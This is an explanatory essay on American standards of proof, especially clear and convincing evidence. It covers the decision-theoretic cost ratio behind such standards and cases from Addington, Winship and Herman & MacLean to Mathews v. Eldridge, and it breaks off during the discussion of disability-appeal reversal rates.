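# Clear and Convincing Evidence and Other Standards of Proof That Rise with the Stakes

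## Standards of proof and the two ways a decision can be wrong

Clear and convincing evidence is a standard of proof in American law. It lies between the ordinary civil standard, under which a claim need only be more likely true than not, and the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts require it for some grave decisions outside criminal law, such as committing a person to a mental hospital against his will or permanently ending a parent's rights in a child. Lawyers often explain it as requiring that the claim be highly probable.

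A middle standard of proof reflects the idea that a decision-maker should be surer before acting when a mistake would do more harm. Courts have the most developed vocabulary for describing how sure to be, but officials who license aircraft or reactors face a similar problem, as do the companies and regulators who must decide how much proof of safety to require before a powerful AI system goes into use.

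### Burden, standard and substantive rule

In everyday legal talk "burden of proof" covers two different things. Underwood (1977), in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, an article on criminal trials, distinguished the location of a burden from its weight. The location is the party who loses if the proof falls short, and this is the burden of proof in the strict sense. The weight is how persuasive the proof has to be, and this is the standard of proof. (American lawyers also speak of a burden of production, which mainly settles whether an issue has enough evidence behind it to go to the jury at all.)

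Underwood thought it misleading to picture the burden of proof as a load that one side carries, because evidence from either side can satisfy it. She preferred to picture a zone of cases too close for the fact-finder (the judge, jury or official who rules on the facts) to decide. The standard of proof sets the width of the zone, and the side with the burden loses any case inside it. Under the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, the zone contains only exact ties. Under the criminal standard, it includes every case in which the evidence is less than overwhelming, including many in which it favours the prosecution. Which side has the burden therefore matters little in most civil suits but a great deal in a criminal trial.

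A legislature can assign the burden of proof without setting the standard. In the Patent Act of 1952, Congress placed the burden of establishing invalidity on whoever attacks a patent but did not specify how strong the proof must be. Microsoft, defending an infringement suit, took that question to the U.S. Supreme Court, which held in *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011) that the standard is clear and convincing evidence. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Reaffirms Clear and Convincing Evidence Standard for Patent Invalidity*, judges by 1952 already understood the presumption that a patent is valid to include a heightened standard as well as an allocation of the burden, and the justices assumed that Congress had adopted both.

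The substantive rule, rather than the burden or standard of proof, determines what has to be proved. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence for indefinite civil commitment. The Texas statute made commitment depend on whether the person was mentally ill and whether he required hospitalization for his own welfare and protection or for the protection of others. Texas could have made commitment harder either by changing these requirements under the same standard of proof, for instance by demanding a recent act of violence, or by keeping the requirements and demanding stronger proof.

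The standard of proof is easy to confuse with the substantive rule when the claim to be proved contains a probability. Suppose a statute allowed commitment of anyone with at least a one-in-four chance of seriously injuring someone within a year. The one-in-four threshold is part of the substantive rule and sets how much danger justifies confinement. A judge might be almost certain that a person's chance is that high, or might only lean towards thinking so. The standard of proof sets how sure the judge has to be, and it could be very strict even though the danger required is well below an even chance.

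### The three American levels

In the *Addington* opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger described a continuum with three levels and gave a typical kind of case for each.

Private disputes over money are at the low end. A homeowner might sue a roofer for the cost of repairing a leak, and the roofer might answer that the leak was there before he came. Society has what Burger called a "minimal concern" with who wins, so the homeowner needs only a preponderance of the evidence, and the two share the risk of a mistaken verdict about equally.

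Criminal prosecution is at the other end. If the state charges the roofer with stealing jewellery from the house, it must prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Here, Burger wrote, society takes on almost the entire risk of error and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

Civil suits that accuse someone of something close to a crime fall between the two. Burger's example was fraud. Suppose the homeowner says the roofer knowingly billed her for a layer of felt he never laid. She still wants only money, but a verdict for her would also damage his reputation. Some jurisdictions reduce the risk of damaging it wrongly by requiring her to prove her case by more than a preponderance. The Supreme Court had already required the government to meet a version of this intermediate standard to deport someone or strip a naturalized American of citizenship. Judges described the standard with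 different combinations of "clear", "cogent", "unequivocal" and "convincing".

Burger had found no study comparing how juries, real or mock, applied all three standards. He guessed that people understand the difference between the lowest and highest standards better than they understand the middle one, and he acknowledged that the truth about how standards affect decisions might be unknowable. He kept the distinctions anyway, partly for their symbolic value, because in cases about individual rights the standard reflects how much a society values liberty.

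### Justice Harlan's concurrence in *Winship*

Nine years before *Addington*, the Court heard a case in which the choice of standard very probably decided the result. In 1967 a New York Family Court judge found that a 12-year-old boy had entered a locker and taken $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law allowed the judge to make that finding on a preponderance of the evidence. When the boy's lawyer said the evidence did not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but answered, "Our statute says a preponderance and a preponderance it is." The boy went to a training school for an initial 18 months, which could be extended until he turned 18, for a possible total of six years.

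New York's highest court upheld this and called the difference between the two standards "tenuous". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *In re Winship* (1970), which extended the criminal standard to juveniles accused of acts that would be crimes if an adult committed them. The majority rejected that description of the difference, pointing to the trial judge's own concession. The concession shows that a conscientious fact-finder can tell the two standards apart and act on the difference, though a single case cannot show how often the standard changes a verdict.

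Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result and wrote separately to explain why standards of proof differ. Later courts, including the Court in *Addington*, have built on his account. Harlan reasoned that a judge or juror cannot know for certain what happened in a disputed past event and can only form a stronger or weaker belief about what probably happened. A standard of proof is an instruction about how confident society thinks the fact-finder should be before reaching a conclusion in that type of case. Because a standard concerns the strength of the fact-finder's belief rather than the amount of evidence, Harlan thought it a mistake to read even the preponderance standard as a direction to compare the quantity of evidence on each side.

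Fact-finders will therefore sometimes be wrong despite their best efforts, in either of two ways. They may accept a false claim (a wrongful grant) or reject a true one (a wrongful refusal). In a criminal trial, a wrongful grant convicts an innocent person and a wrongful refusal acquits a guilty one. Underwood counted the acquittal of a guilty person as an error because it ends the matter for good, as a finding of innocence would. Some lawyers resist calling it an error, since the jury may have followed its instructions perfectly and decided only that the proof was insufficient.

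Who makes the claim determines which mistake counts as a wrongful grant. When a state seeks to commit a patient, it claims that he is ill and dangerous. Wrongly granting that claim means locking up a harmless person, so a strict standard of proof protects the individual. When a manufacturer seeks a licence, it claims that its product is safe. A strict standard then protects the public, because a wrongful grant would put a dangerous product into use.

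Harlan mainly observed that the standard of proof affects how often each error occurs. If criminal courts moved to a preponderance, he wrote, they would free fewer guilty people and convict far more innocent ones. A higher standard does not improve the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point again in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a parental rights case. It explained that notice, lawyers, hearings and rules of evidence put information before the fact-finder, whereas the standard governs only how confident he must be in his conclusions from it.

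Suppose that in each of 100 cases the evidence makes the claim 70% likely, and the fact-finder judges this correctly. Under a preponderance standard, all 100 claims succeed, and about 30 are wrongly granted. Under a standard that requires 90% confidence, all 100 fail, and about 70 are wrongly refused. The stricter standard more than doubles the number of mistakes, but it can still be the better rule if a wrongful grant is a good deal worse than a wrongful refusal, and only then.

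Harlan wrote that, in a rational world, the standard of proof for a given kind of litigation should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. In a suit for damages, a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff is in general no more serious than a mistaken verdict for the defendant, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal case, American society considers it far worse to convict an innocent man than to let a guilty one go. The boy in *Winship* stood to lose his liberty and carry the stigma of a crime, so Harlan thought his case required the same standard of proof as a criminal case. He also concluded that the higher standard would neither obstruct the rehabilitation of young offenders nor make juvenile hearings much slower or more rigid.

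Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the Constitution guarantees a jury and a lawyer but does not mention reasonable doubt, and that judges have no power to add to the rights it lists. His objection concerns who may choose the standard, so it does not affect Harlan's analysis of what they must weigh.

### The cost ratio

Harlan supported his argument with a footnote to John Kaplan, whose 1968 article "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" had turned the same comparison into a formula. Let a wrongful refusal cost one unit and a wrongful grant cost *r* units, so that *r* is the cost ratio, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, then:

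$$\text{expected cost of granting} = (1-p)\,r$$

$$\text{expected cost of refusing} = p$$

$$\text{grant only if } p > (1-p)\,r, \text{ that is, if } p > \frac{r}{1+r}$$

MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy of law notes, *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, give Kaplan's equivalent version, which uses separate terms for how bad each error is. When the errors are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 0.50, the preponderance standard. When a wrongful grant is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75, and when it is nine times as bad, 0.90. In the invented batch of cases, where the claim was 70% likely, refusing is better once *r* exceeds 7/3, or about 2.3.

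Because *r* is a ratio, high stakes alone do not raise the threshold. If both errors become ten times as harmful, *r* and the required proof stay the same. The MIT notes use this point to challenge the usual defence of the criminal standard, asking whether acquitting a guilty person also becomes worse when convicting an innocent one does. A long sentence makes a false conviction for murder terrible, but leaving a murderer free is also worse than leaving a shoplifter free. Anyone who wants a higher standard for more serious matters has to show that the higher stakes mainly worsen one of the two errors.

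The notes also suggest why it roughly cancels out in ordinary damages suits. Once an accident has happened, somebody must bear the loss, and a court that refuses compensation for lack of proof in effect leaves that loss with the injured party. By contrast, declining to punish someone for lack of proof does not punish anyone else.

The formula helps interpret judges' reasoning. In *Santosky*, the majority took New York's use of the preponderance standard to imply that society is "nearly neutral" between the two possible errors, meaning that *r* is close to 1. The majority also insisted that the standard be fixed in advance for a whole class of proceedings, since the parties and the fact-finder need to know how the risk of error is allocated. Kaplan had supposed that in a rational system the required probability would vary with the crime and even with the particular defendant. American constitutional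 law does not allow that. Courts instead compare the typical wrongful grant with the typical wrongful refusal in a given kind of case.

Courts almost never put numbers on any of this. Harlan called the standard phrases "quantitatively imprecise" and quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody has yet found a way to measure the intensity of human belief. The formula therefore helps interpret what judges write about the two errors, but a figure such as 0.75 should not be taken as the content of any legal standard. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe doubted that even this much precision helps. He concluded that the usefulness of mathematical methods for conducting trials and designing their procedures had been greatly exaggerated, and that these methods conflict with other values that trials serve.

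The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of about 91%. DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that jurors who apply this threshold will not necessarily produce ten false acquittals for every false conviction, although many writers have assumed they will. The mix of errors also depends on how many defendants are guilty and on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent. If the evidence against every defendant made guilt 95% likely, a 91% threshold would convict them all, and every error would be the conviction of an innocent person. DeKay added that the Supreme Court has never endorsed a particular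 figure for how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal.

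## Fraud and the meaning of clear and convincing evidence

American judges had been asking for stronger proof of fraud since at least the nineteenth century, long before Chief Justice Burger used fraud as his example of the middle standard in *Addington*. Burger was concerned about the defendant's reputation, but the early opinions show more concern that people would invent stories to defeat a written document.

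### Origins in the courts of equity

England, and later many American states, had two kinds of civil court. Common-law courts applied fixed rules. Courts of equity, under a judge called the chancellor, could grant relief where those rules left someone without a remedy. Several of the fixed rules concerned written documents. The Statute of Frauds made certain oral contracts unenforceable. The Statute of Wills set out how a person could leave land by will. The parol evidence rule stopped a party from using earlier conversations to contradict a final written agreement.

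A claimant who lost under one of these rules could still turn to the chancellor. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the higher standard apparently grew out of such cases. The chancellors worried about fabricated claims, so they demanded stronger proof. Courts of equity later applied the same standard to requests to cancel a written document for fraud. In the *Maxwell Land-Grant Case* (1887), the Supreme Court described it as a general doctrine that nobody could undo a written instrument on a "bare preponderance of evidence which leaves the issue in doubt".

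In *Horner v. Flynn*, a Maine fraud case, Justice Pomeroy (1975) collected the state's older decisions, in which the judges had the same worry. In 1849 the Maine court wanted full and convincing proof of payment for a resulting trust, which can arise when one person pays for land and another takes the title. It thought oral evidence of this kind encouraged perjury and made paper titles insecure. In 1878 it called a deed "a wall of evidence against oral assaults". By then the law had begun to let parties testify on their own behalf, and the judges thought this made strong proof more necessary. In 1894 they applied the rule to a lost deed. One side had an unbroken recorded title going back more than half a century, and the other had to bring strong proof that an unrecorded deed had once existed.

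In *Taylor v. Commissioner of Mental Health*, a later Maine case, Chief Justice McKusick (1984) quoted a long list of such claims from John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence. Besides fraud, the list includes undue influence, the contents of lost deeds and wills, oral promises to leave property by will, oral trusts, and mistakes that both parties made when they wrote down an agreement. Most of these claims set somebody's memory against a document, or ask a court to give effect to something that people normally put in writing.

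The danger is easy to see with wills, because the person who knew best what the will should contain is dead. *Lord St Leonards will*, an article about an English Lord Chancellor whose own will went missing, points out that people do not act on a will while its maker is alive, which is one reason evidence about wills is more open to error or fraud than evidence about a bargain between living people. *Irresolute Testators, Clear and Convincing Wills Law* describes recent American reforms that let judges excuse harmless errors in how a will was executed and correct mistaken terms in it. Because the proof would come from outside the will and after the death, the reformers required clear and convincing evidence both of the error and of what the dead person wanted.

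Fraud was on the old list because it was a ground for cancelling a deed or a contract. Judges also came to require the higher standard in ordinary suits for damages, though the reasons for it are weaker when the cheated person wants compensation and does not ask the court to alter any document.

### Reasons for requiring more proof of fraud

Under the cost-ratio formula, the harm to reputation that worried Burger justifies a higher standard only if it makes a wrongful grant clearly worse than a wrongful refusal, which leaves a cheated person without his money. That may be true for a defendant whose livelihood depends on his good name. But a finding that an employer discriminated against black applicants or that a company fixed prices is also shaming, and plaintiffs in civil rights and antitrust suits need only a preponderance. Fraud's resemblance to a crime doesn't set it apart either. The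 U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Herman & MacLean* that it had held as early as 1914 that a preponderance is enough in a civil suit even when the acts in question could expose the defendant to prosecution.

The older fear of invented stories is about whether evidence is reliable, not how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a buyer says that the seller promised him a meadow that the deed leaves out. If most such stories are false, a sensible judge already treats the buyer's unsupported word as improbable, and the buyer loses even under a preponderance standard. Raising the standard for the same reason would count the weakness of his evidence twice.

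The higher standard might still be justified if jurors are too ready to believe a witness who sounds sincere, since a stricter instruction would offset their mistake. It might also be justified because wrongly granting relief hurts people outside the courtroom, such as lenders and later buyers who rely on recorded deeds. Page made this type of argument in *Sec 351 Evidence Of Fraud In Suit For Rescission*, part of his treatise on contracts. He thought that some courts went too far by requiring as much proof as in a criminal trial, but that the interest in secure transactions justified more than a preponderance. His argument is good when someone wants to cancel a deed, but much weaker when an investor wants damages from the person who lied to him, because nobody's title depends on the result.

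Some judges added that deliberate wrongdoing is uncommon. In 1869 the Maine court reasoned that a charge of malicious burning needs stronger proof than a charge of careless burning, because careless people greatly outnumber malicious ones. Pomeroy applied the same thinking to fraud, where the plaintiff often says that innocent-looking conduct had a dishonest purpose. It takes more evidence to make a rare event more likely than not, so a fact-finder who remembers that fraud is rare will want more evidence even if the standard stays the same. English and Australian courts, which have no middle standard, handle fraud in roughly this way.

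Fraud is also hard to prove because the plaintiff must show what the defendant knew or intended, usually by inferring it from what he did. The federal appeals court in *Herman & MacLean* mentioned this when it required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court replied that the difficulty, if anything, supports a lower standard. Any standard is harder to meet with only indirect evidence of someone's state of mind, so more cheated people would lose under a strict one.

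### The retreat in federal fraud law

*Herman & MacLean* arose from a 1969 offering in which Texas International Speedway sold the public about $4.4 million of securities to build a racetrack. Investors bought the entire issue on the day of the offering, and thirteen months later the company petitioned for bankruptcy. The investors sued most of those who had taken part in the offering, including the accounting firm Herman & MacLean, for misrepresenting or concealing the company's finances. They relied on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a general ban on deception in the purchase or sale of securities. The jury found for the investors on a preponderance of the evidence. The appeals court then ruled that a section 10(b) claim needed clear and convincing evidence, which apparently no court had required for such a claim before.

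The U.S. Supreme Court restored the preponderance standard. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the history was of little help. The old equity cases about cancelling documents had little in common with a modern securities suit, and Congress had passed the securities laws partly because it found the common law's protection inadequate. The defendants risked the shame of a fraud finding, but so did defendants under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, and the Court had accepted a preponderance in those cases since 1943. The plaintiffs were among the people Congress had set out to protect, and Marshall concluded that they should recover if they could show that they had more likely than not been the victims of fraud.

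Marshall reserved clear and convincing evidence for cases that put "particularly important individual interests or rights" at stake, such as deportation, involuntary commitment and the loss of parental rights. Even severe civil penalties did not qualify unless they affected such interests. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Court had accepted a preponderance in a proceeding that permanently barred a man from his profession. Losing a career can be worse than many harms that do trigger the higher standard, but that harm has to be weighed against the harm of wrongly leaving a dishonest broker in business, which exposes his next clients to loss.

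The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach to bankruptcy in *Grogan v. Garner* (1991). A jury had found, on a preponderance of the evidence, that Garner defrauded several people when he sold them corporate securities. He filed for bankruptcy and listed the judgment among the debts he wanted discharged. The Bankruptcy Code does not release a debtor from debts for money obtained by "actual fraud". Garner argued that this exception required clear and convincing evidence, which his creditors had not had to produce. The appeals court agreed with him, partly because bankruptcy is supposed to give debtors a fresh start.

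Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, took the Bankruptcy Code's silence on the standard of proof to mean that Congress wanted the ordinary one, a preponderance of the evidence. He wrote that the fresh start was for the "honest but unfortunate debtor", and that Congress was unlikely to have put the interests of people who commit fraud ahead of those of their victims. The same subsection of the Code also preserves debts for child support, alimony and certain taxes and student loans, some of which clearly require only a preponderance, and it does not treat fraud differently. Stevens added that Congress had chosen a preponderance when it created other fraud claims, for example in the False Claims Act and in the penalties for fraud involving financial institutions.

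Part of Stevens's reasoning assumes what the trial has to establish, that the debtor committed fraud. A standard of proof helps courts decide that question when the answer is uncertain. Some of the people who lose under a preponderance standard will be honest debtors, for whom Congress intended the fresh start. Stevens could weigh their interest against that of honest creditors, and he did call the preponderance standard a fair balance between the two. But describing everyone on the debtors' side as a perpetrator wrongly leaves the honest ones out of the comparison. His stronger argument for the lower standard is based on the wording and structure of the Code.

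The decision also affected whether creditors had to prove fraud twice. Under collateral estoppel, a party who has lost on an issue in one case generally cannot contest it again in another, unless the later case demands stronger proof. Had Garner won, creditors who had proved fraud by a preponderance would have had to prove it again in bankruptcy court under a stricter standard. After *Grogan*, they could rely on their earlier judgment if the two claims had the same elements. The Court still treated *Herman & MacLean* and *Grogan* as good law in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay.

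State courts have not all followed. Stevens wrote in *Grogan* that a large number of states, perhaps a majority, required clear and convincing evidence of fraud. The parties disputed the number, but he did not need to settle it. California requires only a preponderance. Its supreme court held in *Liodas v. Sahadi* that its earlier decisions and the state's Evidence Code should have ended the belief that civil fraud needs more. An appeals court repeated that passage in *Weiner v. Fleischman* (1990), which the legal research company Alexi reproduces. Oregon still requires clear and convincing evidence. In *Onita Pacific Corp. v. Trustees of Bronson*, its appeals court followed a 1987 state supreme court decision and asked whether a jury could have found fraud by that standard. An Oregon investor could therefore win under federal securities law and lose a state fraud claim about the same lie.

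### Patents and other settled arrangements

Patent law kept the higher standard, as *Microsoft v. i4i* confirmed. Wigmore's list already included proof that someone had used an invention before the patent holder. In *E.M.D. Sales* the U.S. Supreme Court cited *i4i* for the general rule that a statute can adopt a heightened standard when Congress uses a term whose settled common-law meaning included one. In *Herman & MacLean*, by contrast, Marshall read the securities laws as a deliberate improvement on the common law of fraud, so the common-law standard was a poor guide to what Congress wanted.

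A patent also resembles a deed, since both are official or formal documents that other people rely on. McKusick noticed that courts often hold a party to the stricter standard when it wants to change an earlier decision or escape its consequences. That pattern fits patents, deeds and wills better than a suit for damages over a lie.

It also fitted the case before him. Henry Taylor had shot a neighbour dead in 1978. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a state mental hospital. In 1983 he asked to live outside the hospital's grounds and report once a week for evaluation and medication. He had to prove that he was not likely to injure himself or anyone else. The trial court, following a 1970 precedent, required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and denied his request.

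McKusick and his colleagues decided that almost no patient could meet that standard, because the patient has to prove that something will not happen in the future. They thought a preponderance protected the public too little, so they settled on clear and convincing evidence. A mistaken release could do serious and irreversible harm, whereas a patient who failed could petition again after six months. Because Taylor had the burden of proof, the higher standard protected the public.

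### The words and what they mean

Judges have never agreed on a single phrase for the middle standard. *Sec 2234 Evidence Necessary For Reformation*, from an older treatise on contracts, reports that courts correcting written agreements usually asked for "clear and convincing" evidence, but sometimes for evidence that was "clear", "clear and satisfactory" or "full and satisfactory". In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted 20 states whose commitment laws required "clear and convincing" evidence, three that added "cogent" and two that added "unequivocal".

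"Cogent" changes little, since convincing evidence is already cogent. "Unequivocal" matters more. Burger observed that the word, taken by itself, means proof that admits of no doubt, which is at least close to the criminal standard and may exceed it. A literal-minded juror might therefore apply the highest standard after hearing a phrase that lawyers treat as the middle one. The Court had used the word in deportation and loss-of-citizenship cases, where the consequences were drastic and the disputed questions were mostly plain matters of fact. It did not require the word for commitment, where psychiatrists can seldom offer that much certainty, but it let states keep it. The jury that committed Frank Addington had heard it.

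Modern definitions describe the fact-finder's state of mind. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires "a firm belief or conviction that it is highly probable" that the claim is true. Mississippi courts have used a more demanding definition. Better Chancery's *Clearly Convincing*, a blog post about practice in the state's equity courts, quotes one that requires a "clear conviction, without hesitancy". A fact-finder can consider a claim highly probable and still hesitate to accept it, so the two definitions could easily produce different verdicts on the same evidence.

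The Ninth Circuit took its definition from *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case about who could use a small river. The Vermejo rises in the Colorado Rockies and flows into New Mexico, where farms and industry had always used all of its water. In 1975 a Colorado steel company proposed to divert some of it. Colorado asked the Supreme Court for a share, and the Court appointed a federal judge, Ewing Kerr, to hold a trial and advise it. Kerr recommended letting Colorado take 4,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). He believed New Mexico could make up for some or all of the loss by wasting less, and that the benefit to Colorado would outweigh any harm.

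New Mexico had shown that a diversion would reduce its users' water supply, so Colorado had the burden of proving both points on which Kerr relied. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that Colorado had to give the fact-finder "an abiding conviction" that its factual claims were "highly probable". She added that its evidence would meet this standard only if it "instantly tilted" the scales when weighed against New Mexico's. This image is less helpful than her first description, because any tilt satisfies a preponderance standard. "Instantly" presumably means the tilt must be large enough to be obvious.

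O'Connor gave two reasons for the higher standard. First, taking water from established users does certain and immediate harm, whereas the benefits of a new use may be "speculative and remote". Second, people need to count on their property rights, though society also wants water to go where it is most useful. She concluded that the state proposing a diversion should bear most, though not all, of the risk of a mistake. Her point about stability is a cost-ratio argument, and it closely resembles the one that chancellors made about deeds. But remote benefits are harder to prove under any standard, so their remoteness does not by itself show that the standard should rise.

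Colorado lost because its evidence was vague. It argued that New Mexico could manage its ponds and canals better but named no specific measure that would save water. In nine years, the steel company had not settled on even a tentative design for its project. It had also prepared no economic analysis and had not studied how its planned reservoir would operate. O'Connor was sceptical of New Mexico too, and called its explanation for thirty years of using less water than it was entitled to "at the very least, suspect". But under the standard she applied, those doubts could not replace evidence from Colorado. She wanted "hard facts, not suppositions or opinions", though she did not expect "unerring proof" of future uses.

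### A higher probability or better evidence

"Highly probable" describes how strongly the fact-finder believes the claim. "Clear" and "convincing" sound more like descriptions of the evidence, and some courts once read them that way. Those courts kept the preponderance standard but said that in certain cases only high-quality evidence could satisfy it. In *Mutual of Enumclaw Ins. Co. v. McBride*, an Oregon court said that the state had followed this approach until a case in the late 1950s. An Oregon statute recognised only two levels of proof, so earlier judges had treated the stricter requirement as part of the preponderance standard. Later judges treated clear and convincing evidence as a third level.

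Maine took longer. In *Horner v. Flynn*, a man had paid $20,000 for a tenth of a company that trained motorcyclists. The seller's documents listed capital of $200,000 and sales of seven simulators to two states, but investors had paid in no more than $11,000 and the company had sold only one simulator. Before the buyer came to inspect the files, the seller had his secretary remove the papers that showed the company's true finances. At trial, the seller asked the judge to tell the jury that evidence of fraud must be clear and convincing, but the judge refused and gave the ordinary preponderance instruction.

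Pomeroy concluded that both of them had the law slightly wrong. He thought a fraud plaintiff needed only a preponderance, but could reach it only with evidence that had a "high capability of inducing belief". Uncertain, ambiguous or contradictory evidence was not enough. The trial judge should therefore have told jurors that only clear, convincing and unequivocal evidence could amount to a preponderance on the question of fraud. The omission did not help the seller, because he had admitted the deception and his lawyer had not asked for the instruction in that form.

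The two readings can lead to opposite results. Suppose again that a homeowner accuses her roofer of billing her for a layer of felt he never laid. She has dated photographs and an engineer's report. He has delivery receipts and an equally qualified engineer who is just as sure. A juror may think it 60% likely that the roofer lied. The homeowner's evidence is good and slightly outweighs his, so she wins if "clear and convincing" describes the quality of the evidence, but she loses if it means that her claim must be highly probable.

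Several pieces of poor evidence can also make a claim highly probable. Suppose she has no photographs, but five neighbours who do not know each other each glimpsed the unfinished roof, and none of them saw any felt. Each glimpse alone would be poor evidence, but five independent ones, with no evidence on the other side, might make the claim 90% likely. A court that insisted on high-quality evidence might still reject the claim.

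Nine years after *Horner*, McKusick argued for overruling it. He pointed out that when both sides have good evidence, the fact-finder may end up barely persuaded, so requiring better evidence does not ensure that he is surer before he acts. McKusick also doubted that jurors could follow Pomeroy's instruction, which required them to ask first whether the plaintiff's evidence could induce strong belief, and then whether all the evidence made the claim more likely than not. Jurors could easily confuse the two questions. Almost every other state and the federal courts already treated clear and convincing evidence as a level of persuasion between preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Maine joined them and defined it as evidence that makes a fact highly probable.

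The quality reading did contain the sensible idea that the thoroughness of an inquiry matters. A fact-finder can reach 80% confidence after hearing one glib witness or after hearing everything a thorough investigation could find, and many people would be more comfortable acting in the second case. O'Connor's complaint that Colorado had not studied its own project reflects a similar concern. But thoroughness is a separate requirement, which a court can impose alongside any standard of proof.

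### Whether the middle standard changes verdicts

The differences between these standards would matter little if jurors decided the same way whatever the judge told them, and Burger suspected that they did. In *Addington* the U.S. Supreme Court noted that states used different standards for commitment and attributed this partly to a belief that the standards "tend to produce comparable results". The bankruptcy judge in *Grogan* wrote that there was no real difference between a preponderance and clear and convincing evidence in disputes of that kind.

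In 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors in civil cases one of the three standards of proof, either in ordinary legal language or as a numerical probability. Jurors given a number found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose, but jurors given a legal definition did not. This suggests that people can apply a middle standard once they know what it is, but that the usual phrases do not make it clear. It does not prove that the standard never matters in a real trial, where lawyers spend time explaining it and jurors deliberate together.

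Judges also apply the standard, often in writing and subject to appeal. McKusick pointed out that Maine's older reading had left appeals courts with almost nothing to check. If fraud needed only a preponderance, an appeals court would uphold a finding of fraud whenever a reasonable person could have thought it more likely than not. If fraud must be highly probable, the court can ask whether the evidence could reasonably support that much confidence. It can then reverse a finding that would survive under the ordinary standard, so the middle standard can change the outcome even if the jury ignored it.

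The clear and convincing standard may have changed the outcome of *Colorado v. New Mexico*, in which Kerr twice recommended the diversion and the Supreme Court twice declined to approve it. It is hard to be sure, because Colorado could not name a single specific way of saving water and might well have lost under the preponderance standard too.

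## How Mathews v. Eldridge balancing sets a standard of proof

Legislatures are mostly free to choose the standard of proof for disputes over fraud, patents and contracts. They have less freedom when the government tries to take away a person's liberty or property, because the U.S. Constitution allows that only with "due process of law". Courts decide what due process requires by weighing three factors from Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge wanted a hearing before, rather than after, the government stopped his disability payments, and the case did not involve the standard of proof.

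### Eldridge's disability payments

Social Security disability insurance pays workers whose medical condition keeps them from any substantial work. Eldridge began receiving it in June 1968 because of chronic anxiety and a strained back, and he was later found to have diabetes. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring his case sent him a questionnaire. He answered that he was no better and named the doctors who had treated him. After reading reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, agency staff wrote to him that they had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. They believed his diabetes was under control, his back did not severely limit him, and his emotional problems no longer kept him from all suitable work.

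The letter gave him a chance to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. The agency made its decision final, the federal Social Security Administration accepted it, and Eldridge learned that his payments would end after July. He sued instead of asking the agency to reconsider. If reconsideration had failed, he could have had a full hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes within an agency, and could eventually have gone to a federal court. If he had won at any stage, he would have received the money he had missed.

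Eldridge relied entirely on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the U.S. Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end someone's welfare payments. A *Goldberg* hearing is close to a trial. The recipient can speak in person, confront hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official must base the decision on the evidence presented there and give reasons. Eldridge agreed that the later hearing available to him would have been adequate if his payments had continued until it took place. Two lower courts ruled for him because they saw no real difference between his interest in uninterrupted payments and a welfare recipient's.

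### The three factors

The first factor, in Powell's words, is "the private interest that will be affected by the official action". The second combines "the risk of an erroneous deprivation" under the existing procedures with the probable value of additional or different safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the function it is performing and the money and administrative work the extra procedure would require.

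Under the first factor, Powell reasoned that Eldridge would get back pay if he won, so he stood to lose only income while he waited. Powell admitted that this loss could be serious. More than a year usually passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing, and according to government figures for 1965, the median income of a disabled worker's family was $2,836 and its median liquid assets were $940. But workers do not have to be poor to qualify for disability payments, whereas people on welfare have almost nothing else to live on. A disabled worker might have savings or a working spouse, and if he became poor enough he could apply for food stamps and other aid. Powell concluded that Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's.

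Justice William Brennan, who dissented with Justice Thurgood Marshall, called this speculative. He noted that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that creditors had taken back their furniture, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Powell's method gives little weight to one family's circumstances. Powell wrote that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

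Under the second factor, Powell doubted that an earlier hearing would prevent many mistakes. Welfare disputes often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, and many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper. Disability decisions depended mostly on reports by doctors, who could explain their findings in writing, and on X-rays and laboratory results, which a reader could assess without hearing testimony. Eldridge could also send a representative to inspect his file and could answer the agency's tentative decision before it became final.

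Eldridge's supporters, including the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, replied that the existing process was plainly unreliable because officials so often reversed decisions on appeal. The two sides measured the reversal rate differently. The highest figure, 58.6%, was the rate among people who lost at reconsideration and then appealed. Of all denials, 12.2% were eventually reversed, but about three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which typically took only two months. The slower stages that followed reversed 3.3% of all denials.

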